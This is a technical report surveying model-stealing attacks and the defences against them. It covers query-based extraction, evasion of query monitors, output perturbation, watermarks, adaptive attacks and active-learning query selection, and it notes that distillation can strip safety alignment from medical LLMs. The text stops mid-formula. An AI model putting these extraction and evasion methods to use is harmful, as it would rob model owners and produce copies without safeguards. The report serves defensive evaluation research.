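# Model stealing defences that current attacks weaken or break

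## What is model stealing, and how do defences try to stop it?

Model stealing, also called model extraction, means copying a machine learning model without seeing its parameters. The attacker sends the model inputs, records its outputs and trains a second model on these pairs until it behaves much like the original. Most commercial models are exposed to this in principle because their owners sell access through an API (application programming interface), which lets customers send inputs and receive outputs while the parameters stay on the owner's servers. Names for the two models vary across the literature. In this report, the original is the target model and the copy is the substitute model.

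*I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2023), a survey of attacks and defences, traces model stealing to 2005, when Lowd and Meek recovered the weights of simple linear classifiers by querying them. Most of the research dates from 2016 or later. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues, 2025) counts 97 papers with methods for stealing a model's behaviour, of which 47 target image classifiers and the rest target other kinds of model, including large language models. Theft of the weight file and side-channel attacks, which infer a model's structure from timing, power use or electromagnetic emissions, are separate problems because neither depends on the exchange of queries and answers that the defences below try to protect.

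### The attack, step by step

Take a target that sorts small photographs into ten classes: cats, dogs, ships, trucks and so on. This is the CIFAR-10 task, which appears in 38 of those 47 papers. An attacker begins by gathering inputs, say 30,000 photographs from the web. A script sends each one to the API and stores what comes back. The stored pairs now form a labelled training set, with the target in the role of the human labeller, and the attacker trains the substitute on it in the ordinary way. Wang and Luan (2026), in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, give the training objective, which in slightly different notation reads

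$$\hat\theta \in \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathcal{L}\big(g_\theta(x_i),\, f(x_i)\big)$$

where $f$ is the target, $g_\theta$ the substitute with parameters $\theta$, $x_1,\dots,x_m$ the queries, and $\mathcal{L}$ a loss that grows as the two answers move apart. The correct label of a photograph appears nowhere in the formula. The attacker does not need to know it.

Suppose the target returns a soft label, the full list of class probabilities, for one photograph: 0.70 for cat, 0.25 for dog and the remaining 0.05 spread evenly over the other eight classes. The half-trained substitute gives 0.40 for cat, 0.40 for dog and 0.20 over the rest. Under cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers ($-\sum_k p_k \ln q_k$, with $p_k$ the target's probability for class $k$ and $q_k$ the substitute's), the loss on this photograph is about 1.05. The lowest possible loss is 0.85, which the substitute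 reaches only by reproducing the target's ten numbers. If the API instead returns a hard label, the top class alone ("cat"), the loss is $-\ln 0.40$, about 0.92, and it falls towards zero as the substitute's probability for cat approaches 1. The attacker can still train, but loses the 0.25 for dog, which gave a hint about where the target's boundary between the two classes runs. *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026) notes that probabilities carry more information per query, and that hard labels can still suffice for an attacker who sends more queries.

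Queries cost money and attract attention, so papers report the query budget, the number of calls the attacker can make. The data budget is the number of distinct inputs the attacker has to send, which is smaller than the query budget if the attacker sends any input more than once. The number of queries needed depends on whether the attacker wants the target's exact weights or just a model that performs similarly. An attacker who knows that the target is a logistic regression can solve for its exact weights with one to four queries per parameter, according to the 2023 survey by Oliynyk and colleagues. That many queries per parameter would be impractical for ResNet-34, a common image network with about 21 million parameters. Knockoff Nets, an attack that aims for similar performance, used 60,000 queries on a ResNet-34, about 0.003 per parameter, and produced a substitute with 76.2% accuracy,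 compared with the target's 78.8%.

The attacker's choice of photographs also matters. Inputs that resemble the target's training data are called in-distribution, and all others are out-of-distribution. For the ten-class model, a new photograph of a cat is in-distribution and a photograph of a teapot is not. The model still returns ten probabilities for the teapot because it cannot abstain, and those probabilities carry some information about its boundaries. The 2025 review by Oliynyk and colleagues grades attackers by the data they hold: data from the target's own training distribution, data from the same problem domain, unrelated data of the same type, or no real data at all. An attacker with no real data has to synthesise queries and may need a large number of them. One such attack used 20 million queries to build a substitute with 88.1% accuracy from a target with 95.5%.

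Auxiliary data is anything the attacker already has besides the target's answers, including pretrained models. A substitute that starts from a network already trained on general photographs needs to learn less from the target than one that starts from random weights. According to the 2025 review, papers often don't report whether the substitute was pretrained, which makes their results hard to compare.

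Two measures describe how good the copy is. With $y_i$ the correct class of test input $x_i$, and $f$ and $g$ now standing for the top class each model returns,

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[g(x_i) = y_i], \qquad \text{fidelity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[g(x_i) = f(x_i)].$$

A substitute's accuracy is how often it is right, and its fidelity is how often it agrees with the target, mistakes included. If target and substitute each misclassify 8 photographs out of 100, both have 92% accuracy, but fidelity is 100% if they make the same 8 mistakes and 84% if they misclassify entirely different photographs. In practice, accuracy and fidelity are often close. For example, the 2023 survey lists an attack that used 30,000 queries on a target with 91.56% accuracy. The substitute reached 80.47% accuracy and 82.14% fidelity.

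The same loop works on other kinds of model with small changes. An encoder turns an image or text into a vector of numbers for use in later tasks, so the attacker trains a substitute encoder to produce matching vectors. A language model returns text, so the attacker trains on pairs of prompts and responses. In *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) write this training set as $\mathcal{D} = \{(q_i, r_i)\}_{i=1}^{B}$, where $q_i$ is a prompt, $r_i$ is a response and $B$ is the query budget, which is only 1,000 in most of their experiments. The response may differ from the target's original wording, because the provider may alter it before release and the attacker may paraphrase it before training.

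Model stealing from language models is usually called distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), a statement accusing three rival laboratories of copying the company's Claude models, points out that AI companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller and cheaper ones. Distillation is an attack only when it is done without the model owner's permission.

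### Why a copy matters

The most obvious loss is the owner's investment. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists computing infrastructure, large stores of data and specialised expertise among the things needed to build a model. A copier instead pays for queries and one training run. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) describes a frontier model as "expensive to train and cheap to query". The copier also avoids the original's fees and daily caps, and can sell access to the copy in competition with it. Legal remedies may be limited. The 2025 review by Oliynyk and colleagues describes models as trade secrets under current legislation, a protection that ends once the secret is disclosed.

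An attacker can also use a copy to prepare further attacks. Many attacks need the model's internals, such as those that compute adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a classifier err. An attacker without access to the target's internals can compute these examples on the copy and send them to the target. The copy need not be very good for this. The 2023 survey reports that an early attack of this kind by Papernot and colleagues, using 6,400 queries, reached fidelity between 61% and 89%, yet 96% to 97% of the adversarial examples also worked on the target.

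Model stealing can also copy a model's abilities without its safeguards. Jahan and Sun (2025), in *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs*, sent 48,000 questions from public medical datasets to Meditron-7B, a medical language model, and fine-tuned a general model, Llama-3 8B, on 25,000 of the harmless question-and-answer pairs. This cost about $12. They then gave each model fifty harmful requests, such as one for a forged prescription. The fine-tuned Llama gave unsafe answers to 86% of them, Meditron to 66%, and the original Llama to 46%. Fifty prompts is a small sample, and Meditron's own safeguards were weak. The comparison with the original Llama is more informative, because it suggests that training on harmless pairs weakened some of the safeguards Llama already had, as well as failing to pass on Meditron's.

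*Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports the same erosion in three substitute models on most of its safety tests. In the worst example it gives, a model from Google's Gemma family, the success rate of harmful requests rose by about 35 percentage points. So Anthropic's warning that illicit copies are unlikely to keep their safeguards has some experimental support, although the company is not a neutral party.

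### Where the defences act

The provider has to keep answering customers, and it seldom knows which of them is copying the model or by what method. Some defences try to prevent the theft by making the copied model too poor to be worth having. Others only detect it, either while it is happening or afterwards. Prevention usually makes the service worse for honest customers, for example by making answers less exact, whereas detection doesn't affect them until it raises an alarm. The 2023 survey by Oliynyk and colleagues therefore suggests applying preventive measures only after an alarm, so that they affect only suspects.

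A defence can intervene earliest by using a monitor, which judges from a client's queries whether the client is trying to copy the model. PRADA, a monitor from 2019, measures the distances between a client's queries and tests whether their distribution is distorted. *JudgeStealer* (2026) explains that the distances between honest queries should roughly follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), which synthetic or systematically chosen queries distort. SEAT counts how often a query comes suspiciously close to an earlier one, and blocks the account when the count passes a threshold. Without a step like blocking, a monitor only detects copying and does not prevent it. Monitors assume that a thief's queries look different from an honest customer's, and the classic ones also assume that the difference shows within a single account. *T2S* (2026) doubts the first assumption because providers find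 malicious users hard to identify in practice.

Other defences change the answers the model returns. The simplest is to return less detail, either by giving only the top class instead of ten probabilities or by rounding the probabilities. This is meant to prevent stealing, but it works only if the attacker needs the missing detail and cannot make up for it with more queries or other data.

Output perturbation alters a model's answers so that they still serve users but mislead a substitute model trained on them. During training, each answer pushes the substitute's parameters in some direction, given by the gradient of the loss. A defence called Maximising Angular Deviation changes the probabilities in the answer so that this push points as far as possible from the direction the true answer would have given. A selective defence by Kariyappa and Qureshi returns wrong predictions only for out-of-distribution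 queries, which spares customers whose inputs resemble the training data. Perturbation relies on the attacker training on the altered answers as they arrive and being unable to recover the originals. The selective kind also relies on stealing queries being out-of-distribution. Wang and Luan call this a common assumption, since the training set is private and an attacker presumably has to use other data, but they say a good defence should also work when it is false.

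For language models, output perturbation takes the form of anti-distillation defences, which make the released text poor training material. Some alter the reasoning trace, the step-by-step text a model writes before its final answer. These defences assume that a text can be made less useful for training while staying useful to readers, and that the attacker cannot repair the damage by rewriting the text or training further. The first assumption is a strong one, since a clear explanation of a proof seems to help a person and a substitute model for much the same reasons.

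A provider can also change the model before offering it to anyone. One approach trains several models to agree on in-distribution inputs and disagree elsewhere, so a thief who queries with unrelated photographs gets answers from models whose decision boundaries don't match. Another approach avoids public pretrained models. Atli and colleagues noticed that in the original Knockoff Nets experiments, the target had started from a network trained on ImageNet, a large public image collection, and the attacker's queries also came from ImageNet. When they trained targets from scratch, the attack worked less well. The first of these preventive defences assumes that the thief's queries differ from those of honest customers, and the second assumes that the thief benefits from a starting point shared with the target.

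The last group of defences helps the owner recognise a stolen model after the theft. A watermark is a signal that the owner plants on purpose. DAWN changes the answers to a small number of queries, and a substitute trained on those answers should repeat the planted errors when the owner later tests it. A fingerprint is a property the model already has. Dataset inference, a fingerprinting method, uses the fact that a model's training examples tend to lie farther from its decision boundary than other inputs do, and checks whether a suspect model shows the same pattern on the owner's private data. Some watermarks alter answers as output perturbation does, but they aim to make the substitute recognisable rather than worse, and Liu and colleagues measure the two kinds of method differently. *Let Them Steal* (2026) observes that the substitute already exists by the time anyone detects the mark.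 Watermarks and fingerprints both assume that the signal passes into the substitute, survives whatever the thief then does to the substitute, and is absent from models that other people trained honestly.

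## When does a defence count as weakened or broken?

Attacks seldom defeat a defence completely. An attack may undo half of a defence's effect, or succeed on one dataset and fail on another. The word "broken" can cover any of these outcomes, so to interpret it, readers need to know what the testers let the attacker do and what they compared the copy with.

### The 2023 comparison

The 2023 survey by Oliynyk and colleagues was an early attempt to record which defences work against which attacks. It has two tables, one for defences that detect theft and one for defences that prevent it. Each row is an attack, each column is a defence, and a cell holds one of three marks. "Mitigated" means a paper reported that the defence worked against that attack. "Limited effect" means the attack's performance fell by less than 5%, or a monitor raised the alarm too late. "Broken" means the defence was completely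 ineffective, even if on only one dataset. Extra symbols mark results that were claimed or guessed without an experiment.

By these rules, the simplest defence, returning only hard labels, had already failed. Several attacks worked well against it, and the survey calls it unreliable. Two early monitors had also failed: PRADA, and one by Kesarwani and colleagues that estimates how much of the input space a client has covered. Both had caught the first attacks but missed later ones designed to evade them. Two output perturbation defences, Maximising Angular Deviation and the selective defence by Kariyappa and Qureshi, had mitigated older attacks, but a newer attack, Black-box Dissector, broke both. Nobody had yet broken any of the later monitors.

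That last verdict is weaker than it sounds, because every "mitigated" mark for a later monitor comes from the paper that proposed the monitor. The only entry from anyone else is an untested claim that one of these monitors has limited effect against encoder theft. About four in five cells across the two tables are empty because the survey found no information on those pairings of attack and defence. Oliynyk and colleagues also note that research on model stealing had not yet widely considered adaptive attackers, so many of the successes probably came against attacks that did not account for the defence.

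The one-dataset rule is strict, but it suits a defence presented as general. A provider protecting a single model would rather know how well the defence works on that model's task. A bigger problem is that the marks do not record how much a defence harmed honest users, or how good a model the attacker could have built without access to the target.

### What the attacker is allowed to do

Model stealing research borrowed the idea of an adaptive attack from work on adversarial examples. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines it as an attack built after the defence is completely specified, using knowledge of the defence and limited only by the threat model. If the defender then changes the defence, the attacker can change the attack in response. The paper also recommends running many attacks and counting the most successful one for each image. The equivalent in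 model stealing would be to report the best substitute that any of the attacks produces.

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) treats a test against an attacker who doesn't know about the defence as only a sanity check. According to the paper, one sign of a poor adaptive attack is that it does no better than an attack that ignores the defence. In one case, the supposed adaptive attack averaged several perturbations, each from an attack that was already failing, so averaging them was unlikely to help.

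In *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) re-examined five privacy defences meant to stop an attacker from working out whether a given example was in a model's training data. Earlier evaluations, which used weak attacks and did not look separately at the most exposed examples, had underestimated the leakage by a factor of about ten.

Failing a weak test is enough to show that a defence is weakened or broken. *DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) tested nine defence settings for language models against an attacker who sends each prompt once and trains on whatever comes back. A more skilled attacker can always do the same, so a defence that fails this test needs no further testing. Passing it shows only that the defence stops an attacker who uses this simple method.

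Even an adaptive attacker needs limits, because almost any defence will fail against someone with unlimited queries and a copy of the training data. The threat model sets these limits. The 2025 review by Oliynyk and colleagues found that only a small fraction of 47 papers on stealing image classifiers stated a threat model explicitly, and that some of those did not follow it in their experiments. The review recommends that every paper specify:

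- the attacker's data, and any overlap with the target's own training data
- whether the attacker knows the target's architecture
- which models start from pretrained weights, and what data those weights came from
- what the target returns: labels, probabilities or explanations
- the query budget, including any queries the attacker spends on a validation set

Oliynyk and colleagues sort attacks into 24 combinations, based on four kinds of data, three kinds of output and whether the architecture is known. They argue that two attacks can be compared fairly only within the same combination. Few such comparisons exist, since a quarter of the combinations had no papers and none had more than eleven. They favour testing defences against attackers who know a lot, because these show the worst case. They also ask researchers to report fidelity as well as accuracy, include the target model's accuracy,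 and publish negative results. Their discussion of defences mostly points out a lack of guidelines. Testing against adaptive attacks is standard practice in work on adversarial examples, and they call for similar guidelines for model stealing.

The review also separates the query budget from the number of queries an attack needs. If a paper allows 50,000 queries but the substitute stops improving after 10,000, a reader who sees only the larger figure will think the attack is less efficient than it is. The difference matters especially for monitors, which may cut off a suspicious client after as few as 100 queries, while most experiments in the review used between 10,000 and 50,000.

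### Query budget, data budget and interface profile

*What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) proposes a threat model for language models that describes an attacker by three things, $(Q, D, P)$. $Q$ is the query budget, $D$ is the data budget, counted in prompts, and $P$ is the interface profile, which describes what the API lets a customer send and what it returns.

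An attacker who has 5,000 mathematics problems and can afford 10,000 calls could send every problem twice and keep the better answer, or resend only the problems that were answered wrongly the first time. With 3,000 calls, the attacker would have to choose which problems to send. In earlier papers on output perturbation for language models, the number of calls $Q$ generally equals the number of prompts $D$ and the attacker sends each prompt exactly once, which rules out these strategies. Libon and colleagues see no particular reason for the two numbers to be equal. Good new prompts are costly to write, whereas the price of another call depends on the provider's fees and limits, and on how well the attacker can evade those limits.

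In this framework, everything the attacker does on their own computers counts as free, including deleting garbled passages, throwing out wrong answers and training the substitute as many times as they like. This work does cost money, but the provider can't control it or rely on it as a barrier. So if a short clean-up script restores the value of the altered answers, the defence has failed within its own threat model.

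The interface profile has three parts. The first covers what the attacker can send: the prompt and, on some APIs, sampling settings, earlier conversation turns or a prefill (the opening words of the model's own answer). The second covers what the provider does to an answer after the defence has acted on it, such as filtering it, cutting it short or replacing the reasoning trace with a summary. The third covers what the attacker gets back: text, and sometimes also the probabilities of individual tokens (the word fragments a language model reads and writes) or the model's calls to outside tools. These features change over time. Anthropic removed prefill from its Claude models starting with Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, while DeepSeek still offered it in 2026. A defence tested without prefill may not protect an API that allows it.

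The framework can also describe other kinds of defence. Rate limits and account bans reduce $Q$, and watermarks require the attacker to avoid detection as well.

Libon and colleagues say that an attacker's budget should reflect what the attacker could afford compared with the next-best option, such as training a similar model from scratch, rather than the size of the benchmark the researchers chose. They also suggest a minimum, the matched-utility budget. A defence that makes answers worse forces honest customers to ask again, and an attacker should get at least as many attempts as they do. If the altered model answers a problem correctly half the time, and each attempt is independent, a customer needs two attempts on average, so an attacker with 5,000 problems should get at least 10,000 queries. A stronger perturbation causes more retries and so raises the minimum budget.

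The query budget and interface access that a test gives the attacker can decide the result. When Libon and colleagues tested antidistillation sampling, a defence that steers the model's choice of words, either a larger query budget or a one-word prefill undid most of its effect. They therefore want papers that propose a defence to report results for several threat models, and providers to repeat the test whenever the interface changes.

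They also write that $Q$, $D$ and $P$ fully specify a threat model. That seems too strong, because none of the three covers the auxiliary data and pretrained models that the attacker already has. The 2025 review's list includes pretrained models, and the figures below show that these models can matter more than any defence.

### What to compare the copy with

If a substitute reaches only 60% accuracy, the defence may be good, or the attack may have been one that would have failed anyway. To tell which, testers need to run the same attack against the same target without the defence. Jiang did this by generating the target's answers to 10,000 prompts once and storing them. Each defence then altered the same stored answers, and every substitute had the same starting model and training settings. Differences between the substitutes therefore could not come from the target giving better answers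 in one run than in another.

If a defended target and the undefended target it is compared with differ even slightly in accuracy, or if only one started from pretrained weights, some of the gap between their copies may have nothing to do with the defence. Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2025), in *Attackers Can Do Better*, ran 180 versions of an attack against each of three CIFAR-10 classifiers, with accuracies of 91.8%, 93.6% and 97.1%. The stronger attackers reached higher fidelity against more accurate targets, because substitutes reproduce a target's correct answers much better than its mistakes. In the same experiments, substitutes trained from scratch copied targets trained from scratch better than they copied targets that started from pretrained weights.

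With a matched baseline, one can work out how much of a defence's effect an adaptive attack undoes. Suppose that a substitute reaches 90% accuracy without the defence and 60% with it. The attacker then adapts and reaches 84%. The recovered share is

$$R = \frac{a_{\text{adapted}} - a_{\text{defended}}}{a_{\text{undefended}} - a_{\text{defended}}} = \frac{84-60}{90-60} = 0.80.$$

The defence had cut accuracy by 30 points and the attacker recovered 24 of them, or 80%, so most of the defence's original effect has gone. Under the 2023 survey's rules, the defence could still count as having mitigated the attack, because accuracy remains more than 5% below the undefended level.

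In *The Distillation Game*, Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) trained two kinds of substitute on reasoning traces from a target protected by antidistillation sampling. The standard substitute trained on all the traces equally. The adaptive one gave more weight to the traces that would most improve its performance on the task, which required no extra queries. On GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems, the defence lowered the standard substitute's accuracy by 23 points and the adaptive one's by only 5, so the recovered share was about 78%. Applying the same reweighting to undefended traces changed accuracy by less than 1%. This check matters because some adaptations improve an attack whether or not the target is defended. If the adaptation in the worked example had also raised the undefended substitute's accuracy from 90% to 93%, the defence would still be lowering the substitute's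 accuracy by 9 points, not 6.

The recovered share is unreliable when the original effect is small. On MATH, a harder set of problems, antidistillation sampling lowered the standard substitute's accuracy by about 6 points, from 15.2% to 9.0%, and the adaptive substitute's by about 2 points. The recovered share is therefore roughly 70%, but the 9.0% has a standard error of 1.3 points, so the true share could be quite different.

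### What the attacker could do without the target

The Copy stolen from the undefended model is the upper end of the comparison. The lower end should be the best model the attacker could build without access to the target, using only their own data and pretrained models. Papers often omit this lower baseline, and including it can reverse the conclusion about whether a defence works.

Suppose first that an attacker with the same three results (90% with no defence, 60% with the defence and 84% after adapting to it) could have reached 58% without access to the target. Access to the undefended target then adds 32 points. The defence cuts this gain to 2 points, and adaptation brings it back up to 26. The recovered share is still 80%, and the attacker has regained most of the benefit of access to the target.

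If the attacker could have reached 82% alone, the 60% substitute is worse than their own model, so they would discard the altered answers and use that model instead. The defence has then lowered the attacker's result from 90% to 82%, and adaptation recovers only 2 of those 8 points.

| | Attacker reaches 58% alone | Attacker reaches 82% alone |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from access, no defence | 32 points | 8 points |
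| Gain with the defence, before adaptation | 2 points | 0 points |
| Gain with the defence, after adaptation | 26 points | 2 points |
| Recovered share of the real effect | 80% | 25% |

In the second case, the defence mostly holds, but it protects much less because the target's answers never gained this attacker more than 8 points.

*Thief, Beware of What Get You There* (2021) shows how much a substitute's accuracy can depend on its starting weights. Its experiments repeated the Knockoff Nets attack on a target with 78.4% accuracy on Caltech256, a collection of photographs of everyday objects. With 10,000 queries, a substitute that started from ImageNet weights reached 78.1%, while the same network without pretrained weights reached 20.1%. The pretrained network still needed labels for the new task, but those could have come from a source other than the target. Only a separate run with the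 attacker's own labels would show how much the target added.

For language models, the no-access baseline is easy to measure by testing the substitute before it has seen any of the target's answers. In Jiang's experiments, a defence that removed the reasoning and returned only the final answer lowered the substitute's score on a mathematics test from 67.8% to 31.4%, by far the largest effect of the nine settings. But 31.4% was substantially worse than the substitute's score before any distillation. A sensible attacker would notice this and not train on those answers, so the defence's true effect is smaller than the 36-point drop.

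These comparisons suggest calling a defence weakened when an adaptive attack within the stated threat model undoes a substantial part of its real effect, and broken when the remaining effect is too small to change whether the theft is worthwhile. There is no natural cut-off between the two, because a five-point accuracy gap may be trivial for a hobbyist but decisive for a company whose product competes on accuracy.

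### The cost to honest users

Any provider can stop theft by returning nonsense, so a defence has to be judged by its effect on customers as well as on thieves. Jiang measures both on the same tests. Protection is the substitute's score with the defence divided by its score without it, and harm to customers is the proportion of the target's own score that the defence removes. Removing the reasoning hurt customers more than thieves. The target's mathematics score fell from 78.4% to 12.6%, a loss of 84%, while the substitute lost 54%.

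A defence can make the target worse for customers in ways that an accuracy score doesn't show. In tests by Allouah and colleagues, antidistillation sampling lowered the target's accuracy on GSM8K by about 5 points and made answers take 2.9 times as long to generate. They also had a language model grade the reasoning traces from 1 to 5 on whether a reader could identify and check each step, and the traces from antidistillation sampling scored lower than the undefended ones. A human rater graded 30 of the traces without knowing which version of the target had written each one, and mostly agreed with the model.

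Other defences affect customers only by making them wait longer for answers. *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work* (2022) describes a system that makes each client solve a computational puzzle before getting an answer, with harder puzzles for clients whose queries appear to extract more information. In the paper's tests, the running time at most doubled for legitimate users and rose more than a hundredfold for most attackers. That is a good ratio, but achieving it depends on telling the two groups apart, so an adaptive attacker would try to look like a legitimate user.

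### False alarms

The main harm from monitors, watermarks and fingerprints is to people they wrongly accuse. If a service has 100,000 honest customers and 10 thieves, a monitor that catches every thief and flags 1% of honest customers will raise 1,010 alarms, of which 1,000 are false. A provider could hardly block accounts on that basis. A detection rate therefore means little without the false-alarm rate at the same setting, measured on honest traffic that the designers did not use to choose the threshold. Liu and colleagues report both rates this way in their October 2026 benchmark, and also run one ownership test on models unrelated to the target.

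Ownership tests need such controls because two models can resemble each other even when neither was copied from the other. Oliynyk and colleagues report in their 2023 survey that dataset inference, the fingerprint based on distance from the decision boundary, wrongly identified an independent model as stolen when that model's training data came from the same distribution as the owner's.

To apply the recovered share to monitors, testers can measure the effect as the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate. A monitor that flags 95% of standard attacks and 5% of honest clients has an effect of 90 points. If it flags only 14% of adaptive attacks, the effect falls to 9 points, so the attacker has undone 90% of it. Testers should also report the substitute's accuracy at the moment of the alarm, because an alarm after 40,000 queries is useless if the substitute was good enough after 20,000.

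### How far a result carries

Most tests of model stealing use a narrow set of tasks. Of the 47 papers in the 2025 review by Oliynyk and colleagues, 45 used CIFAR-10, MNIST (handwritten digits) or Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), and only 8 used CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. None of the 47 attacked a vision transformer, a type of network that was among the most accurate on CIFAR-10 at the time. Attacks generally work better on MNIST than on harder datasets, and one that queries the model with random noise succeeds on MNIST but fails on CIFAR-10. An attack may therefore fail on a difficult task even without a defence, and a careless evaluator would credit the defence for the failure.

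The effectiveness of a language model defence can depend just as much on the task. Removing the reasoning ruined the mathematics performance of Jiang's substitute, but its score on a programming test rose slightly, from 91.5% to 93.9%. Jiang suggests that code contains its own reasoning, so a substitute can learn from the finished program. An average over several tests, or a single verdict on the defence, would hide this difference. Jiang tested only one pair of models, both from Alibaba's Qwen family, and copying may be easier between related models than between unrelated ones.

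Who tests a defence also matters. Oliynyk and colleagues point out in the 2023 survey that inventors of attacks and defences may each know their own method better and put more work into it. In one example from their tables, Orekondy and colleagues, who devised Knockoff Nets, found that returning only labels had limited effect on their attack, while Atli and colleagues, who were looking for defences against it, reported that the same measure mitigated it.

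Some defenders try to break their own work. The proof-of-work paper includes two adaptive attacks designed to stress its system. This is better than testing only old attacks, but people who have just built a defence have little reason to keep looking for weaknesses once their own attacks fail. The strongest evidence that a defence lasts comes from a serious attempt to break it by someone with no stake in the result. The 2023 tables show no such attempt on any of the later monitors.

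## How do better queries and auxiliary data strengthen the attack?

An attacker can get a better copy from the same number of queries by choosing inputs more carefully or by using better data and pretrained models. Although many papers have focused on choosing inputs, the evidence suggests that data usually matters more. This affects the many defences that rely on attackers having to send unusual inputs.

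### Choosing which inputs to send

Suppose an attacker has 100,000 public photographs but can make only 10,000 queries. Picking photographs at random wastes some queries on answers that the substitute could already predict. Active learning, a family of methods for reducing human labelling, is meant to avoid this waste, and *ActiveThief* (Pal, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) applied it to model stealing. The attack sends a random first batch, trains a substitute on the answers and runs the substitute on the remaining photographs, which uses no queries. A scoring rule then picks the next batch, and the loop repeats, usually ten times.

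The simplest rule scores uncertainty. With $g_k(x)$ the substitute's probability for class $k$, it picks the inputs with the highest entropy:

$$H(x) = -\sum_k g_k(x)\ln g_k(x).$$

A photograph that the substitute rates 0.98 cat and 0.02 dog has an entropy of about 0.10. One that it rates 0.5 for each has an entropy of 0.69, so the attacker sends that one. Entropy has a weakness, which is that the most uncertain photographs may all be much alike. The k-center rule looks for diversity instead, choosing the input whose predicted probabilities lie farthest from those of anything already sent:

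$$x^* = \arg\max_{x \in P}\ \min_{x' \in Q}\ \lVert g(x) - g(x')\rVert^2,$$

where $P$ is the unused pool and $Q$ the set of past queries. Pal and colleagues also tried a rule based on DeepFool, a method for making adversarial examples. It finds how far each photograph has to move before the substitute changes its answer, and picks those that need the smallest change, since they lie closest to the decision boundary. The attacker sends only the original photographs, never the altered ones. A combined rule uses DeepFool to make a shortlist and k-center to remove near-duplicates from it.

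In the hard-label experiments, these selection rules helped only a little. On CIFAR-10 with 30,000 queries, random selection from public images gave 76.8% fidelity and the combined rule gave 78.4%. By comparison, increasing the number of queries from 10,000 to 30,000 added 13 points with random selection. The rules helped more on a set of German traffic signs, where the best gain was about 5 points at 10,000 queries. The source of the images mattered far more than the selection rule. On CIFAR-10, 100,000 images of random noise gave 10.6% fidelity, close to the 10% expected from guessing.

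*Marich* (Karmakar and Basu, 2023) selects queries with three filters. The first keeps the inputs on which the substitute's predictions have the highest entropy $H(x)$. The second groups these inputs by their gradients $\nabla_x H(x)$, which describe how the entropy changes as the input changes, and keeps a few from each group. The third selects inputs on which the substitute and target are likely to disagree. Measuring disagreement on a new input would require a query, so the attack finds past queries $x'$ on which the loss $\mathcal{L}(g(x'), f(x'))$ is still high and sends the candidates closest to them.

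Marich's clearest success was against a logistic regression that classified handwritten digits with 90.8% accuracy. Using 1,863 images of handwritten letters as queries, it produced a substitute with 74.0% accuracy, compared with 52.6% for the best rival query-selection rule. Against a CIFAR-10 network with 91.8% accuracy, 8,429 ImageNet queries produced a substitute with only 56.1% accuracy. The rival rules reached at most 42%, but a substitute that misclassifies almost half of its inputs would be of little use to most attackers.

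A single half-trained substitute may be bad at identifying informative inputs, so Jindal, Goyal and colleagues, in *Army of Thieves*, train five different networks and choose inputs for which the combined predictions are uncertain. One version averages the networks' probabilities and takes the entropy of the average. The other takes the entropy of their votes, $-\sum_k v_k \ln v_k$, where $v_k$ is the share of networks that choose class $k$. If four networks predict "ship" and one predicts "truck", the vote score is 0.50, and if all five predict different classes it is 1.61. The two versions can differ because the vote score ignores how confident each network is. If all five networks give 0.6 for cat and 0.4 for dog, the vote score is zero, but the entropy of their average is 0.67.

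With 30,000 queries against a CIFAR-10 target, the five networks voting together reached 82.9% accuracy. In the same comparison, a single ResNet-34 trained on randomly selected inputs reached 75.6%, slightly better than either of the two ActiveThief rules tested, at about 74.2%. The choice of inputs probably does not explain the improvement, because the ResNet-34 in the group, trained on the inputs the group chose, reached at most 74.2%. EfficientNet, a stronger network in the group, reached 87.6% alone, more than all five together. All five networks started from ImageNet weights, so much of the gain probably came from having good pretrained networks.

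*MExMI*, by Xiao, Ye and colleagues, instead uses estimates of whether an input was in the target's training data. It gets these from membership inference, an attack that relies on models tending to be more confident on their training examples. MExMI runs this attack on the substitute, without extra queries to the target, to filter the pool before each round. After each round, it gives the target's outputs on suspected training examples five times as much weight as the rest. When the query budget runs out, it trains the substitute further on the suspected training examples it never sent to the target.

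MExMI reached 94.1% fidelity on CIFAR-10 with 16,000 queries, compared with 82.9% for ActiveThief with the same DeepFool rule. But a third of the 150,000 images in the pool were the target's training images, and few real attackers have such a pool. When Xiao and colleagues used a pool of the same size with no training images, MExMI reached 79.1% and ActiveThief 76.3%, so the advantage fell from 11 points to 3. The filter that cleans the pool by selecting likely training images was harmful when used alone, because this pool contained none and the filter discarded most of it.

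### Attacks that make their own inputs

An attacker with no pool at all can train a generator, a network that turns random numbers into images. In the attack called DFME, introduced in *Data-Free Model Extraction* (2020), the generator $G$ and the substitute $g$ have opposite goals:

$$\min_{g}\ \max_{G}\ \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\mathcal{L}\big(g(G(z)),\, f(G(z))\big)\big],$$

where $z$ is the random input and $f$ the target. The attacker alternates between training the generator to make images on which target and substitute disagree, and training the substitute to match the target on them. The generator's images need not look like anything a person would recognise.

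Training the generator is the expensive part. To increase the disagreement, the attacker has to know how the target's answer would change if each pixel changed slightly. Anyone with the target's weights could compute this directly. DFME has to estimate it by making small changes to an image and querying the target again:

$$\hat\nabla_x \mathcal{L} = \frac{d}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \frac{\mathcal{L}(x+\epsilon u_i) - \mathcal{L}(x)}{\epsilon}\,u_i,$$

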